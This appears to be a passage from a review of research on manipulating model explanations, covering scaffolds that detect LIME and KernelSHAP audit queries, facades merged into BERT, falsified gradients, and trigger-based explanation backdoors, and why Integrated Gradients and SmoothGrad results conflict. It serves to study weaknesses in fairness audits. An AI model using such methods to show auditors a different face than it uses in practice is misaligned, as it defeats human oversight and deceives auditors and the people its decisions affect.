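Switching to a different explainer causes the developer more trouble than changing the explainer's settings, although scaffolds built to fool KernelSHAP also had some success against LIME. KernelSHAP's queries are more realistic than LIME's, so a detector trained to recognise them may sometimes recognise LIME's as well.

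### What the auditor can see

An auditor with access only to an online service can't tell whether its outputs come from an ordinary network, a scaffold or a model that the company runs only for auditors. In *SoK*, a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) note that manipulation is particularly difficult to detect when a third party's online interface provides the explanation.

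In that situation, the company may not need to manipulate the model, because it could falsify the explanation instead. Ferry and colleagues describe research in which a simple, fair-looking surrogate model serves as the explanation of an unfair one. An auditor can avoid this by computing the attributions herself, but she still depends on the outputs that the service returns.

An auditor with the code and weights can look for extra parts in the model, though fine-tuning adds none. The loan score is a special case because nothing in it is hidden. The auditor can read the weights of 400.1 and −1,000, but she will probably draw the wrong conclusion from them.

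This makes scaffolds most useful against an auditor who can only send queries. False gradients are most useful against an auditor who has the weights, since she is more likely to use gradient methods. A developer who expects both kinds of audit could put a scaffold around a network with a facade, but an auditor with the code would see the scaffold.

Wang and colleagues expect that some technique can mislead each attribution method, but say it is unclear whether one model could mislead them all. They say their facade would not affect LIME or SHAP, but report no test of this. The loan score comes closest to misleading every method. LIME would also give income and taxes huge attributions if the auditor ran it on the loan score itself, because LIME adds noise to the two columns separately. The auditor can still undo the trick by adding the two contributions together.

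Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend using several attribution methods that are as different as possible. Disagreement between methods is weak evidence of manipulation on its own, however, because they often disagree about models that haven't been manipulated too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

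Choosing a method that has passed earlier reliability tests doesn't prevent manipulation either. Heo and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM had passed a set of "sanity checks", which randomise a network's weights or training labels and test whether the heatmap changes. Passing shows that the heatmap depends on what the network has learned, but a developer can use that dependence to control the heatmap.

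Noppel and colleagues showed that explanation-aware backdoors can make attributions misleading only when an input contains a particular trigger. Testing more inputs may therefore not reveal the manipulation if none of them contains the trigger.

### Why results for Integrated Gradients conflict

Integrated Gradients attributions hardly changed when Wang and colleagues added a facade to BERT, but they showed "42" in Anders and colleagues' image experiments. Implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey define as the requirement that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions, seems to explain the first result. Integrated Gradients satisfies this requirement. Wang and colleagues argue that their merged and original models, though not completely equivalent, are similar enough for the method to give similar results.

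But the rule covers only models that agree on *all* inputs, not those that agree only on real data. In the loan example, taxes are 40% of income at every point on the straight path from an all-zero baseline to the record of the woman with an income of 1, so the original and manipulated models give identical scores along it. Integrated Gradients still gives income an attribution of 0.1 for the original model and 400.1 for the manipulated one. The scores along the path determine the sum of the attributions. But how that sum is divided among the features also depends on how the score changes when income changes and taxes don't, and the two models differ enormously in that respect.

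The small size of the facade's own contributions explains its failure better than implementation invariance, which can't explain it alone. For a logit, the Integrated Gradients scores of two added networks are the sums of their separate scores. Suppose the original classifier's scores are 3 for "sparkles", 0.8 for "film" and 0.2 for "the". If the facade's output changes by only 0.02 along the path and all of that change is attributed to "the", the merged model's score for "the" is 0.22 and the ranking stays the same.

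When Wang and colleagues tested the facade alone, it did mislead Integrated Gradients, which ranked the first word highest in 100% of the sentiment and inference examples. In the merged model, other attributions must therefore have outweighed the facade's false one. In principle, a facade could have larger effects by giving one word a score of 10 and another −10, like income and taxes in the loan score. But its training objective rewards only the share of attribution at the text itself, not large contributions along the path.

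The original model's gradients were also an obstacle, at least for sentiment, where the facade worked much better after Wang and colleagues shrank those gradients before merging the models.

Anders and colleagues could change every weight in the network, so they did not have to overcome a frozen original model. Their detailed results include networks trained specifically to falsify Integrated Gradients. Such training can change the gradients at the unrealistic images between the baseline and the photograph, where changes hardly affect accuracy.

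The way the heatmaps were drawn may also have helped. They show absolute values summed across the colour channels, so a large negative score looks the same as a large positive one. The pixels in the "42" could therefore have had large scores of opposite sign that cancelled in the total, which would satisfy the rule that the scores add up to the change in output while still producing a bright false pattern.

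By contrast, the networks of Dimanov and colleagues may have used gender less after retraining, in which case the lower Integrated Gradients score for gender was accurate.

### Why results for SmoothGrad conflict

The difference between the SmoothGrad results is harder to explain by the training target, because neither study trained against SmoothGrad directly. Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 against the plain input gradient, and the model lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy before SmoothGrad was misled. Wang and colleagues trained their facades against gradient times input and misled SmoothGrad on film reviews without reducing accuracy.

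One difference is that VGG19 had to recognise 1,000 kinds of object with the same weights that produced the false gradients, while the facade only had to make one word look important. The facade could do this over a wide region around each text. When Wang and colleagues tested the sentiment facade alone, the first word received 99.3% of the attribution on average, with or without SmoothGrad's noise.

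The two studies also defined success differently. Heo and colleagues wanted a heatmap that looked convincingly wrong across a whole photograph, while Wang and colleagues counted how often one word ranked highest. A word can keep the top rank even when averaging weakens the manipulation. The table shows the first word's average share of the attribution in the merged models.

| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad |
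|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67.8% | 58.9% |
| Inference | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Questions | 11.4% | 17.1% |
| Biographies | 56.7% | 38.8% |

SmoothGrad reduced the false attribution on three tasks, by almost a third for the biographies, but increased it for question answering. In most texts, it did not change which word ranked first for attribution.

### How well each case shows that the model still uses the hidden feature

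The proof is strongest when the manipulation leaves the predictions exactly the same. Adding the same function to every logit does this, as does the loan score on records that obey the tax rule. A biased background sample doesn't change the model. In these cases, we don't need an experiment to show that the decisions still depend on the same things as before.

Slack and colleagues also know which features their biased models use, because they wrote the rules themselves. This claim is more convincing for the LIME scaffolds than for the KernelSHAP ones, which sent some real records to the surrogate.

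The facade preserves a model that learned its own rules, which is closer to what an auditor would meet in practice. The evidence that the original biography classifier of Wang and colleagues relied on gender, though, comes largely from the attributions for pronouns. Swapping "he" and "she" and counting the changed predictions would test this more directly.

No model did well on Pruthi and colleagues' gender task without the hidden pronouns, so the task gives good evidence that the model used them, even though nobody wrote the model's rule by hand.

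The best evidence for fine-tuned image networks is the deletion test that Heo and colleagues ran on DenseNet121. They report no comparable test for their income classifier, the example closest to the fairness audit that motivated the work.

The evidence from Dimanov and colleagues is the weakest, because it rests mainly on accuracy comparisons with networks that had no access to the protected feature.

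### Use outside research

The dishonest developers in these studies are hypothetical. Researchers built the manipulations to demonstrate weaknesses, and none of the studies in the table reports a company using one to deceive a real auditor. Wang and colleagues describe their facade as a worst-case stress test rather than a practical method for adversaries.

Anders and colleagues came a little closer to practice by first testing the loan manipulation on two credit-risk datasets. The datasets' licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants instead. The unpublished tests could have shown that the method works on credit data, but not that a lender has used it.

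The lack of a reported case in these studies is weak evidence of how common manipulation is, because successful manipulation would go unnoticed. But a dishonest company also has easier options than retraining a network to produce false gradients. It can remove the protected column while keeping others that carry the same information, choose which records the auditor sees, or write a misleading explanation itself.
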